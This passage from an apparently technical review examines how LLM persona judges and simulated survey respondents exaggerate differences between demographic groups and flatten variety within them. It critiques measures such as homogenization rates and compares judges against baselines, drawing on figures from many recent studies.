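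The human sample has to be large. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another prefer response A, and the evaluator asks 200 people in each group about one pair of responses. The 95% confidence interval for the real gap would run from about 0 to 20 percentage points, so the evaluator could not show that a judge predicting a 20-point gap had exaggerated. With 2,000 people in each group, the interval would run from about 7 to 13 points. Using many pairs of responses helps, but answers from the same person tend to be correlated, so the evaluator should calculate the interval by resampling people rather than individual answers.

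### Tests of newer models

Tests of more recent models have mostly used survey questions, which are less direct evidence about a persona judge. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the demographics, party and ideology of American survey respondents. The predicted gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Two samples of real people differed by at most 9% on the same measure, so chance doesn't explain the excess.

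The largest gap came from GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model the researchers ran in October 2026. They tested it on only one of their three surveys, at a low reasoning setting. It also answered all the questions for a persona at once, while the other two models answered each question separately, so the comparison doesn't show that stronger models exaggerate more.

Bang and colleagues also report that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the models' answers as in people's. This ratio is harder to interpret because flattening also raises it. In the earlier example of two groups of five, group membership explains 11% of the variance in the real ratings but 100% of the variance in the ratings from the judge that only flattens, even though that judge gets the gap between the groups exactly right. GPT-6.1-Sol's answers varied less than half as much within each party as people's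 did, so flattening must account for part of its 7.6 ratio.

The same caution applies to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models on American and international surveys. Its "stereotyping index" is the share of variance that a demographic label explains in the model's answers minus the share it explains in people's answers. In one striking case, political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in Americans' confidence in banks and up to 67% in the models' answers.

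Chen and colleagues also measured gaps directly. They took the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale and subtracted the lowest share from the highest. For Sonnet, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. Some of that excess is probably noise, because the human shares came from the full surveys while the models answered for only about 100 respondents per question, and the difference between the highest and lowest of several small groups tends to be large by chance. Noise can't explain the most extreme results. For example, on a question about government responsibility, education groups differed by under 5 points in reality and by 74 in the model's answers.

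In other tests, some models reversed the difference between groups. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared adults under 35 with those 65 and over in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. The younger adults were lonelier in all four countries, by 0.89 to 1.30 points on a scale from 3 to 9. Mistral Small 4 portrayed the older adults as clearly lonelier in three of the countries, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in two. DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction right in all four.

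Models can also vary in which group differences they distort. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tested partisan personas on questions about their own party and the opposing one. GPT-5.1 overshot the human result on the persona's own party and went in the wrong direction on the opposing party. Gemini went in the wrong direction on the persona's own party but came close to the human result on the opposing party.

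Some evidence suggests that models do not generally exaggerate differences between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared groups on tasks that included rating websites and making moral decisions, and found that models often gave very similar answers for groups whose human members differ substantially. Exaggeration may be easiest to find in political surveys because party labels carry strong, familiar associations.

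### Why judges exaggerate

One explanation is that a label activates a stereotype. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how common a trait is in a group when the trait is more common there than elsewhere. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, give the example of red hair, which about 10% of people of Irish descent have, compared with under 2% of people worldwide. Their model of the error is:

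predicted average = (1 + γ) × group's real average − γ × other group's real average

If γ is 0, the prediction is correct. If γ is the same for both groups, the predicted gap is (1 + 2γ) times the real one. On ten American policy questions, the average γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, which implies predicted gaps 2.2 to 4.3 times the real ones. For people who guessed the parties' positions, the average γ was 0.44, which implies a gap 1.9 times the real one.

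Jeoung and colleagues asked the models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on a scale, then compared the answers with where the parties' supporters placed themselves. The absolute numbers probably overstate the models' error, because a party can be more extreme than its supporters. Comparing the models with people who answered the same question is fairer, and it suggests that these older models stereotyped more than people do, although γ varied widely between questions.

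In the loneliness study, when GPT-5.6 Terra answered as individual French adults, its answers showed an age gap of −0.23 points, against a real gap of −1.00. When it estimated the distribution of scores for each age group directly, the gap was −0.95. The model evidently had accurate information about the groups but did not use it when answering as individual members.

Instruction tuning is a second possible cause of exaggeration. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models shrank the differences between demographic groups to about 70% of their real size, while their instruction-tuned counterparts roughly doubled them. They suggest that tuning gives a model one dominant character, the helpful assistant, so a persona becomes the assistant's impression of somebody else. They also mention the simpler possibility that tuning makes a model's answers less varied in general.

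The simpler explanation could account for a lot of the exaggeration. If tuning raises each of the judge's probabilities in the 60/40 example to the fourth power and rescales them, 0.6 and 0.4 become about 0.84 and 0.16. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 67 without any new belief about either group. Instruction-tuned judges do make much sharper predictions, as the normalised entropies of 0.919 and 0.274 show. Consistent with this explanation, *SimBench* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were more accurate than base models on questions where people largely agree, and less accurate where people disagree.

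Sharpening can only enlarge a difference that already exists. The invented gap between women and men on offensiveness was 0.018 in the base judges and 0.043 in the instruction-tuned ones. On the same task, both kinds of judge exaggerated the gap between Asian and White annotators by about the same amount. Some of the error therefore seems to come from the original training on text.

A third cause is that a profile tends to push ratings upward whichever group it names, as Occhipinti and colleagues argue. This is largely true for politeness, and the push improves the judges' scores because judges without a profile rate emails as too impolite. Yet only 5 of 11 profiles moved the judges in the direction that the group actually differed from the average. The researchers describe the same upward push for offensiveness, but in their figures the White profile lowers the ratings of instruction-tuned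 judges by 0.026, so the push there depends at least partly on the label. An evaluator can separate the general push from the effect of the label by comparing profiles with one another, as in the table of gaps above, and not only with the judge's ratings when it has no profile.

Finally, the exaggeration may already be in the persona. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) built partisan personas for GPT-4o mini and removed statements from them one type at a time. The full personas produced a larger gap in feelings toward the two parties than a national survey found. Removing only the statements about hostility between the parties reduced the gap to the survey's value, and removing more statements reduced it below that value.

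## Testing for lost variety within groups

A persona judge can get the gap between two groups right and still give everyone in a group the same answer. To test for this, an evaluator compares the variation in the judge's answers within a group to the variation in the members' own answers. The result is harder to interpret than a gap between averages, because a simulated group should vary as much as the real one, but predictions about individuals should vary less than their real answers.

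### Open-ended answers from 16 groups

In 2023, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared chatbots with 3,200 people from 16 American groups defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open-weight models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, all now long out of date. The researchers told each model to speak as a group member living in America. They asked what life is like for that group, what the speaker thinks about issues such as immigration, and whether certain messages are toxic. For each question, they collected 100 answers from the group and 100 from each model playing a member.

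Because the answers were free text, the researchers measured variety in four ways:

- the share of words and two-word phrases in an answer that appear in fewer than 5% of the other 99 answers
- the average distance between the embeddings of two answers
- the total variance of the embeddings
- the number of points on a five-point scale that the 100 answers cover

Responses from all four models varied less than people's responses on nearly every measure for nearly every group. Those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five points on the scale.

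The four measures are not independent evidence. If all the embeddings have the same length, the average cosine distance and the total variance are proportional, so they must agree. Counting how many points on a scale the answers cover is crude, because a 98–1–1 split covers as many points as an even three-way split, and a view that 1% of people hold will be missing from 100 answers 37% of the time. People also placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 placed most of the models' answers, and a classifier that avoids the ends of a scale would make the models look less varied than they are. But the measures that use the text directly also show less variety in the models' answers, so the overall finding looks sound.

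It is a finding about simulation, though, because each prompt named only a group and the model answered it 100 times.

Wang and colleagues also studied tasks where an evaluator wants varied answers that don't have to match any real group, such as brainstorming the possible harms of an app. All four models could produce their widest range of answers without demographic labels. Three did so when given short descriptions of invented people, with details such as a cat's name and a favourite meal.

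### Imitations, names and temperature

To test for misportrayal, the researchers also asked people outside a group to answer as if they belonged to it. They then checked whether each model's answers were closer to these imitations or to what members wrote about themselves. Six measures of closeness and four models gave 24 comparisons per group on the question about what life is like. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people.

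Each group also answered two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons per group. The imitations were significantly closer in 32 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for both people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. Wang and colleagues suggest that misportrayal is worst where outsiders mention an identity more often than members do. White Americans, for example, rarely bring up their own race.

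Some of these results may reflect variety more than content. The average distance between two sets of texts depends on how spread out each set is as well as how far apart their centres are. If outsiders' imitations resemble one another more than members' answers do, they will be closer on average to almost anything a model writes.

The researchers found no misportrayal when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to reword a text more positively. On these tasks, the identity made little difference to what people or models wrote. The toxicity task is the closest of their tasks to what a persona judge does, so misportrayal is probably a bigger risk in a judge's written explanations than in its ratings.

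They tried two remedies. The first replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names distinctive of a group, such as Darnell Pierre or Emily Miller. Names often brought the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, though not in every model, and they helped less for White men and women. The names may not explain all of the improvement, because the instruction also changed. Models were told to speak "exactly like" the named person instead of from a group's perspective. Names also can't convey impaired vision or a non-binary identity, for which misportrayal was among the worst.

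The second remedy was to raise GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and then 1.4. At 1.4, its answers contained more rare words and phrases than people's, but only because its output had become gibberish. Its answers still varied less than people's on the other three measures.

### Simulated people with long profiles

A group label leaves out almost everything about a person, so a long profile might restore the variety. Peng and colleagues tested this with their digital twins by varying how much information they gave GPT-4.1 about each person. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the predicted and real answers, as a fraction of the scale's range. An accuracy of 0.75 on a seven-point scale means the predictions were off by 1.5 points on average.

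| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to about 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |

Answering at random scored 0.629. On a different set of questions, people who answered twice matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.817. Most of the twins' accuracy therefore came from predicting what a typical person would say. The long profiles helped more with ranking people, but the correlation of 0.197 overstates their contribution, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and a model that responds to the version can reach 0.080 without any information about the person.

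The twins' answers varied less than people's on nearly all of the 164 outcomes, and significantly less on 140 of them after correcting for the number of tests. Their spread was typically 63% of the human spread, which is too small for a simulated population and about three times too large for predictions with a correlation of 0.2.

One of the 19 studies shows the same problem where predictions were unusually good. Participants described an event they had or had not controlled, then rated how much control they had over their lives. Among those who described an event they had controlled, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.16 for people and 0.86 for their twins, a ratio of 0.74. Calibrated predictions with that much spread would need to correlate at 0.74 with people's answers, but the correlation was 0.555 for an outcome from this study that Peng and colleagues use to show how much a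 long profile can help.

Each of those ratings averaged the answers to three questions, which hides some of the lost variety. The twins answered the three questions more consistently than people did (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency between questions, was 0.951 for twins and 0.830 for people). Averaging smooths out differences between one person's answers, so it reduced the spread of people's ratings more than the twins'. If the three questions behaved alike, the ratio for a single question would be about two-thirds. An evaluator who asks for several ratings of a response should therefore compare the spread of each rating before combining them.

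Peng and colleagues argue that the model doesn't move far enough from its default answers. As evidence, they point out that the twins with full profiles were closer to twins with no profile (an average distance of 0.175) than to the people they represented (0.252). They treat this as a failure, but a perfectly calibrated predictor would usually give the same result. Let V be the variance of people's answers and r the correlation between predictions and answers. The average squared distances are:

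from the average answer: r²V

from people's real answers: (1 − r²)V

The predictions are closer to people than to the average only if r is above about 0.71. At r = 0.2, the squared distance from people is 24 times the squared distance from the average. The same reasoning applies to the evidence offered for stereotyping, that the full-profile twins were closer to the demographics-only twins (0.132) than to people.

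The limited information in the profiles explains much of the low correlation. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the profiles and up to 650 participants' answers to the target question, but its correlation stayed below 0.29. Unless another method could extract much more information from the profiles, the right predictions would vary less than 30% as much as people's answers do.

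Other data can justify more variety, so no single ratio can serve as a target for every judge. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-out questions from the same survey. The best correlation was 0.590, so those predictions should have nearly 60% of the spread of the human answers.

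Peng and colleagues also calculate each ratio across all participants at once, so an exaggerated gap between groups can hide lost variety within each group. In their study of hidden fees, the twins' fairness ratings varied less than people's, and the twins also exaggerated liberals' support for regulating the fees. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) found lost variety without an exaggerated gap. Its twins' answers about trust in the health system bunched near the centre of the scale, while neither the twins nor the people differed significantly by age, gender or education.

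Lost variety can also look like bias against particular groups. If people with moderate views also tend to give moderate answers, a model that gives everyone answers near the middle will be more accurate for them, whatever its training data contained. This could explain why the twins in Peng and colleagues' study were more accurate for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The researchers suggest instead that the training data represents these people better.

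### Distance from the group's typical answers

Zhong and colleagues measured variety within groups directly. They took 1,000 people from the World Values Survey, gave seven models six facts about each person (age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status) and asked the models to answer 55 of the survey's questions as that person. Their main measure, the homogenization rate, is the share of people for whom the model's 55 answers are closer to the group centroid than the person's own answers are.

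With profiles, the rate ranged from 28% for Llama-3.1-8B to 83% for Qwen2.5-72B. Zhong and colleagues compare these rates with a human baseline of about 50% and conclude that most of the models replace individuals with stereotypes.

The measure doesn't support that conclusion. If a model knows only a person's group and is scored by absolute error, its best prediction for every question is the group's median answer. Those answers are at zero distance from the centroid, so the model's homogenization rate is 100%, apart from any person whose own answers all match the centroid. A model that made the best use of all six facts would also score near 100%.

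Errors lower the rate. In the earlier example of five people who rate a response 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the centroid is 5, and four sets of predictions give these results:

| Predictions | Homogenization rate | Spread relative to people's | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 (all correct) | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 (the average for everyone) | 80% | 0 | 2 |
| 5, 7, 3, 4, 6 (the right ratings, shuffled) | 40% | 1 | 4.4 |
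| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 (the same wrong rating for everyone) | 0% | 0 | 11 |

The perfect predictions and the worst ones have the same homogenization rate. Meeting the 50% baseline doesn't show that individual predictions are good either, because Zhong and colleagues calculated it by comparing each person with a randomly chosen member of the same group. A model that gave each person the answers of a random member of their group would meet it.

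Small changes in random error can also change the rate a lot. Suppose everyone deviates from the centroid by the same typical amount, independently on each of the 55 questions. A model whose random deviations were 10% smaller than people's would score about 78%, and one whose deviations were 10% larger would score about 24%. The effect would be smaller with real people, because some are much more typical of their group than others.

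Zhong and colleagues also ran a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, recalculated the rate each time and found that the real rate was significantly higher than the shuffled rates for all six facts in five of the seven models. This shows that those models' answers depend on demographics, but a model that used demographics correctly would pass the test too. The test also doesn't show that demographics account for most of the rate. For Qwen2.5-72B, the real rate was on average 5.4 standard deviations above the shuffled ones. If the shuffled rates varied about as much as chance would suggest for 1,000 people, the real rate of 83% was only about six percentage points above them.

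The table shows each measure with a profile and then with a chat history instead. Accuracy here is the correlation between the model's answers and the person's across the 55 questions. It can be high even when the model has no information about the person, because some questions get higher answers than others from nearly everyone. The spread ratio and the gap ratio are more informative. The spread ratio is the model's spread within groups divided by the human spread, and the gap ratio is the model's distances between groups divided by the human distances.

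| Model | Accuracy: no information, profile, career chat | Homogenization rate | Spread ratio | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510, 0.494, 0.486 | 28% → 20% | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.52 → 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336, 0.605, 0.527 | 55% → 44% | 0.75 → 0.52 | 1.03 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599, 0.550, 0.593 | 69% → 47% | 0.49 → 0.44 | 1.40 → 0.47 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400, 0.614, 0.575 | 67% → 52% | 1.04 → 0.72 | 1.77 → 1.25 |
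| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547, 0.606, 0.532 | 80% → 40% | 0.57 → 0.47 | 1.40 → 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558, 0.617, 0.603 | 83% → 72% | 0.57 → 0.38 | 1.46 → 1.10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584, 0.613, 0.539 | 81% → 32% | 0.55 → 0.69 | 0.95 → 0.79 |

When given a profile, QwQ-32B caricatured groups without flattening them, and GPT-5.1 did the opposite. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest homogenization rate, but its answers varied only 58% as much as people's. Its rate was probably low because its answers were similar for everyone and clustered away from people's answers.

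Even these flattened answers probably varied too much to be good predictions. The 31-attribute personas that Suchecki and Florès tested explained 19% of the variance in people's answers, so good predictions based on them would have √0.19, or 44%, of the human spread. Predictions from a profile with only six facts should vary less, particularly within a group whose members already share one of those facts, but the answers from all seven models had more than 44% of the human spread.

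### Replacing the profile with a conversation

When chat histories replaced the profiles, the homogenization rate fell for all seven models, from an average of 66% to 44%. But the spread ratio also fell for six of the seven, and accuracy in the career chats fell for every model except Qwen2.5-7B. These declines count against Zhong and colleagues' conclusion that conversations contain evidence about the individual that overrides the stereotype. Such evidence should have made the models' answers vary more within groups and match people better.

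GPT-5.1 is the exception on spread: its answers became more varied, with its ratio rising from 0.55 to 0.69, but they were also more often wrong. Its accuracy fell from 0.613 to 0.539, below the 0.584 it achieved with no information about the person, even though the drop in its homogenization rate to 21% in the career chats looks like the greatest success in the study.

Three other models also did worse with career chats than with no information. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the researchers combined 20 attempts into one set of answers when the model had no information, which removes some random error.

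The conversations didn't help because of how Zhong and colleagues made them. GPT-5 wrote the user's side from the demographic profile, as requests for career or investment advice. It couldn't see the person's survey answers, so it invented any opinions or quirks it added. If a model based its answers on those details, they would move away from the group centroid without getting closer to the real person's answers.

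The researchers tried 80 real conversations from PRISM. In three of the four models, the answers were significantly further from the group centroids with a conversation than with a profile. The researchers measured only distance from the centroids, so the result doesn't show whether the answers moved toward what those users think.

The effect of conversation length varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V3's homogenization rate fell gradually, from 79% with a profile to 62% after one turn, 57% after three and 37% after five. Qwen2.5-72B's rate stayed above 70% throughout. GPT-5.1's rate was still 81% after three turns but fell to 24% after five, when users had written an average of 172 words. Evidence about a person rarely accumulates that suddenly, so the drop may reflect a change in how the model interprets the task.

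In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues turned some of each person's own survey answers into statements such as "this user strongly values family" and added them to the profile given to GPT-5.1. The homogenization rate rose from 81% to 93%. The researchers suggest that the statements acted as further demographic clues. The rate could equally have risen because the statements removed errors, and we can't tell which explanation is right without accuracy figures.

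The conversations reduced caricature more clearly. The gap ratio fell for all seven models and ended below 1 for five, which means those five understated the differences between groups.

### Measuring variety in a judge's choices

When people choose between two responses, a simple measure of a group's variety is how often two of its members disagree. If 60% prefer response A, two randomly chosen members disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If a judge's simulated choices for the group split 90–10, two simulated members disagree only 18% of the time. The evaluator should calculate this rate for each pair of responses and then average the results. Pooling all the choices first would count differences between pairs of responses as differences between people.

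With few human raters, the formula underestimates disagreement. Counting the pairs of raters who disagree avoids this problem. If three raters choose A and two choose B, 6 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, or 60%, while the formula gives 48%.

An evaluator who has the judge's probabilities doesn't need to sample choices. If the judge gives A a probability of p₁ for one member and p₂ for another, the chance that they disagree is:

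p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

The average over all pairs of members is directly comparable to the human rate. This comparison tests whether the judge preserves the group's disagreements, even if it attributes views to the wrong members.

To test the individual predictions, the evaluator should compare the spread of the group's probabilities with r × SD, measuring both r and SD within that group. If the personas contain only the label that defines the group, every member should get the same probability, and any variation is noise.

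### Why answers lose variety

Cross-entropy, the training objective that Wang and colleagues blame for flattening, penalises it, because a model minimises cross-entropy by reproducing the real share of each answer. In the earlier example of a group that splits 70–30, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.95 would increase the model's expected loss from 0.61 to 0.93.

The training text itself may still lack variety. A model learns from what people write about a group as well as from what its members write. If most texts that name a group repeat the same few themes, an accurate model of those texts will repeat them too. This explanation fits the results on misportrayal, but it can't fully explain the results on ratings, because the base models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested spread their probabilities widely, while the instruction-tuned versions did not.

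That contrast points to the later training. One common method rewards a model for answers that human raters like and penalises it for moving too far from its starting point. If β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a model starts with a 60–40 split between two opinions, and raters prefer the way the more common one sounds. If the difference in reward is 2β, the split becomes 92–8. The reward doesn't depend on how many people in the group hold each opinion.

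The best evidence for this explanation comes from comparing base models with tuned versions of the same models, as Occhipinti and colleagues and Grief-Albert and colleagues did. Kinzinger and Hartmann also cite Binz and colleagues (2026), who found that post-training made several families of models less like people in behavioural experiments. The evidence from Wang and colleagues is weaker. They suggest that alignment made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 especially flat, but those models differed from the other two in many ways. They included Wizard Vicuna Uncensored as a model that had not gone through alignment, and it was flat as well. Its developer had removed moralising answers from the training data, but it was still a chatbot trained on example conversations, so its results don't show what a base model would do.

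Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into an answer, affects variety most when the evaluator keeps only the most likely answer. Otherwise its effect can be small. Peng and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for their main results, which would turn a 60–40 split into about 64–36. Wang and colleagues used 1.0, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and still found that answers lacked variety. Less randomness is better for predictions about individuals. When Peng and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0, the correlation rose from 0.197 to 0.232 and accuracy from 0.748 to 0.752.

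The remaining explanation is that models fall back on a default answer. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, Llama-3.1-8B had to say how much confidence a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia has in elections. It chose the third of four options and explained, "I default to a middle option". This can make a simulated population too uniform, but that doesn't mean a judge should just move further from its default. If the twins' only error were staying too close to the default, real differences between people would be larger than predicted, and the calibration slope would be above 1. The estimated slope is between 0.3 and 0.4, so when the twins depart from the default, they mostly do so in ways that don't match the person.

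Adding more models to a panel of judges may not restore much variety either. When Zhong and colleagues gave the seven models no information about the user, the correlations between the models' answers ranged from 0.59 to 0.93. Some of that agreement is legitimate, because most people answer certain questions the same way. But averaging the models' verdicts will preserve any default they share.

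## Testing whether the judge predicts individuals or only their groups

In the 60/40 example, a judge got 60% of choices right without telling any two members of a group apart. Accuracy therefore means little until the evaluator compares it with that of simpler methods on the same choices.

### Six baselines

| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Chance | The judge has some information about what people prefer |
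| The same judge without a persona | The persona helps |
| The same judge with demographics only | The rest of the persona adds something to the labels |
| The most common answer in the person's group | The judge can distinguish between members of the group |
| The same judge with another person's data | The gain comes from this person's data, not from examples in general |
| The person's own most frequent answer | The judge predicts how the person's answers change from item to item |

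Chance is the weakest baseline, because a judge can beat it by recognising responses that nearly everyone likes. The demographics-only baseline is much harder to beat. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, for example, were barely more accurate with a full profile than with 14 demographic facts.

The group's most common answer should come from people who share every label in the persona. Otherwise, a judge given a user's age and religion could beat the majority answer among Catholics just by using age. Several members of the group also have to rate the same pair of responses, and the evaluator has to leave out the rating that the judge predicts.

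Another person's data is a useful control because any scored examples teach a judge how people use the scale. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, gave Qwen3 models up to nine scored examples, either from the expert whose scores the judge had to predict or from other experts. The expert's own examples usually produced better agreement. On five of six criteria, nine of these examples also helped the judge identify the ideas that the expert had scored above their own median. This measure depends little on how strict an expert is, so the judges had probably learned more than each expert's typical score.

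Controls like these also show when a judge rewards the appearance of personalisation. In *APM* (2026), researchers told a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no facts about the user. This instruction raised the model's personalisation score by 369% with a judge that had no user profile either.

Comparing the judge with a baseline that always predicts the person's most frequent answer helps test whether the judge has learned more than the person's habits. Some people rate nearly everything 8 out of 10, and others rarely express a preference. A judge that learns such a habit becomes more accurate without learning which responses the person likes. If the judge chooses between two responses in shuffled order, with no ties allowed, always answering "A" is right only about half the time, so a simple rule such as "pick the longer response" is a better baseline.

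### The first test of persona judges

In 2024, Dong and colleagues compared persona judges with people's own answers. GPT-4 picked the chatbot response a user preferred in 72.8% of pairs from PRISM, and the answer a respondent had given in 63.5% of pairs from OpinionQA, which consists of Pew survey questions. Chance is 50% in both. In a harder task, GPT-4 had to work out which of two reactions to a news article a person had written, and it was right 59.1% of the time.

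Much of this accuracy didn't depend on the persona. Without one, the judge scored 68.5% on PRISM and 57.5% on OpinionQA, which would mean the persona added about 4 and 6 percentage points. These gains are uncertain because, according to the paper, the comparison used Command R+, but the figures with a persona match GPT-4's. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the user's religion, it was right in 723 of 995 PRISM cases (72.7%), so the other eight facts in the profile made no measurable difference.

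The paper doesn't compare the judge with a baseline that gives everyone the most common answer to each question. If an average of 65% of OpinionQA respondents chose the more common answer, this baseline would have beaten GPT-4. PRISM doesn't suit this comparison, because participants held their own conversations and so rarely rated the same responses.

Dong and colleagues blame the low accuracy on uninformative personas, a problem they call persona sparsity. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for instance, is little help in guessing which drinks they like. The researchers thought a model's certainty ratings might be lower in such cases, so they used the ratings to pick out confident predictions, with a cut-off of 80 out of 100.

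| GPT-4 | Confident cases | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 120 of 991 (12%) | About 90% | 70% |
| OpinionQA | 480 of 3,015 (16%) | 80% | 60% |

The gain is large, but an evaluator who keeps only the confident cases discards more than four-fifths of the data, and the remaining cases may be unusual. On PRISM, when GPT-4 knew only the user's religion, it was still confident in 92 cases and right in 88% of them. The researchers' explanation is that one response in these pairs is often so much better that the persona doesn't matter. A judge given no persona could also get such cases right.

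On OpinionQA, confidence did depend on the profile. With only religion in the profile, the number of confident cases fell from 480 to 10. The confident cases might therefore be those where the user fits a stereotype. On a question about gun control, for example, a judge is likely to report higher confidence for a conservative Republican than for a moderate independent. The judge doesn't have the user's answer, so the cut-off can't remove a conservative who unexpectedly supports stricter laws. It removes people whose profiles don't point clearly either way, for whom individual evidence matters most.

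This explanation appears untested. An evaluator could test it by comparing the judge's accuracy with that of the group's most common answer, using only the cases where the judge is confident. If the two were equally accurate, the judge's confidence would reflect only knowledge of the group.

The cut-off also doesn't transfer between models. Llama 3 70B was confident in 76% of PRISM cases, and GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on OpinionQA when it was confident than when it wasn't. When Hirota and colleagues applied the same cut-off to newer models, it removed less than 0.32% of predictions on every criterion. An evaluator would need real ratings to choose a cut-off for each model, and no cut-off helps if the model is equally certain of every prediction.

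Dong and colleagues also gave the same task to crowdworkers, three of whom read each of 300 OpinionQA profiles and guessed the respondent's answer. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and an average of 59.6% for individual workers. GPT-4 was right on 79% of its 48 confident cases and people on 71% of their 42, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The similar overall accuracy fits the view that the profiles contain too little information, but it would also occur if people and models relied on the same stereotypes.

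### Learning from a person's past judgments

If profiles are uninformative, examples of a person's earlier choices might work better. He and colleagues tested this with 32 professional annotators, who made 4,200 judgments about which of two chatbot responses was more helpful or more harmless. They could also answer "neutral". Afterwards, they watched replays of their sessions and explained their choices aloud.

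The judge saw between one and eight of an annotator's earlier judgments, sometimes with the annotator's spoken reasons, and predicted that annotator's answers to other items. The researchers tested 64 combinations of model, number of examples and type of example, using four models that are all now out of date. Average accuracy was 48.0% for harmlessness and 51.0% for helpfulness. The table shows the difference between these averages and each baseline in percentage points.

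| Baseline | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | +14.7 | +17.7 |
| The same judge without examples | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| The same judge with other annotators' examples | +2.8 | +4.4 |
| The annotator's own most frequent answer | −1.9 | +4.2 |

Examples from the annotator being predicted worked significantly better than examples from other annotators on both tasks. On harmlessness, the advantage grew from zero with one example to 4 points with eight, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine personalisation. On helpfulness, it was already 4 points with one example and barely changed with more.

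On average across setups, the judge did not significantly beat the annotators' own most frequent answers on either task. Including reasons raised accuracy to 50.5% and 53.7%. The best-performing setup, which the researchers recommend, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons. It reached 58.1% and 55.8%, about 8 and 9 points above the annotators' most frequent answers. This lead is probably inflated, because the researchers picked the setup out of 64 using its results on the same items. They also don't report a significance test against this baseline.

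Much of the average gain from examples seems to come from judges learning annotators' habits. Annotators answered "neutral" in 44% of the harmlessness judgments and 31% of the helpfulness judgments, while judges without examples did so at most 4% of the time. On harmlessness, two of the 21 annotators account for all of the average gain. Examples raised the judges' accuracy from 12% to 53% for one of them and from 21% to about 45% for the other. For the remaining 19, accuracy fell by an average of 0.3 points. The two annotators presumably answered "neutral" most of the time, which a judge can learn from a few examples.

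*From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) describes a judge that made a similar mistake with recommendations, predicting too often that users would play what a service recommended. The paper's explanation is that a pre-trained model lacks information about how often people accept recommendations. A judge with the wrong base rate can be less accurate than a rule that always gives the most frequent answer, even if the judge's predictions partly reflect the user's tastes.

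### When an annotator disagrees with the others

He and colleagues regard another result as the decisive test of whether their judge captures individuals. Three annotators judged each item, and the consensus was the answer that at least two of them gave. Individual annotators disagreed with the consensus in 20.2% of harmlessness judgments and 23.3% of helpfulness judgments. A method that always predicts the consensus gets all of these wrong by definition. The judge correctly predicted 36.7% of the dissenting answers on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness, which the researchers say is impossible with group-level information alone.

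But guessing at random among three answers would recover 33.3%. A method can score above zero here by getting the consensus wrong. The paper's figures imply that when the annotator agreed with the consensus on a harmlessness item, the judge departed from it about 48% of the time.

According to the appendix, the judge was more likely to depart from the consensus when the annotator had done so, by 11.7 points on harmlessness and 14.7 points on helpfulness. When both departed from it, they gave the same answer 61.7% of the time on harmlessness and 63.2% on helpfulness, compared with 50% by chance.

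A judge given no information about the annotators could produce both results. Items that annotators disagreed on are probably closer calls than unanimous ones, so any judge would miss the consensus on them more often. And if two annotators were neutral while the third had a preference, the third probably preferred the response that a generic judge would also pick. To rule this out, the researchers would need to run the judge on the same items without examples or with other annotators' examples, but the paper reports neither comparison.

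Some of the disagreement may also be noise that no judge could predict. Suppose all three annotators picked among the three answers at random. All three would agree in 1/9 of cases and exactly two would agree in 6/9, so where a consensus existed, the chance that a given annotator belonged to it would be:

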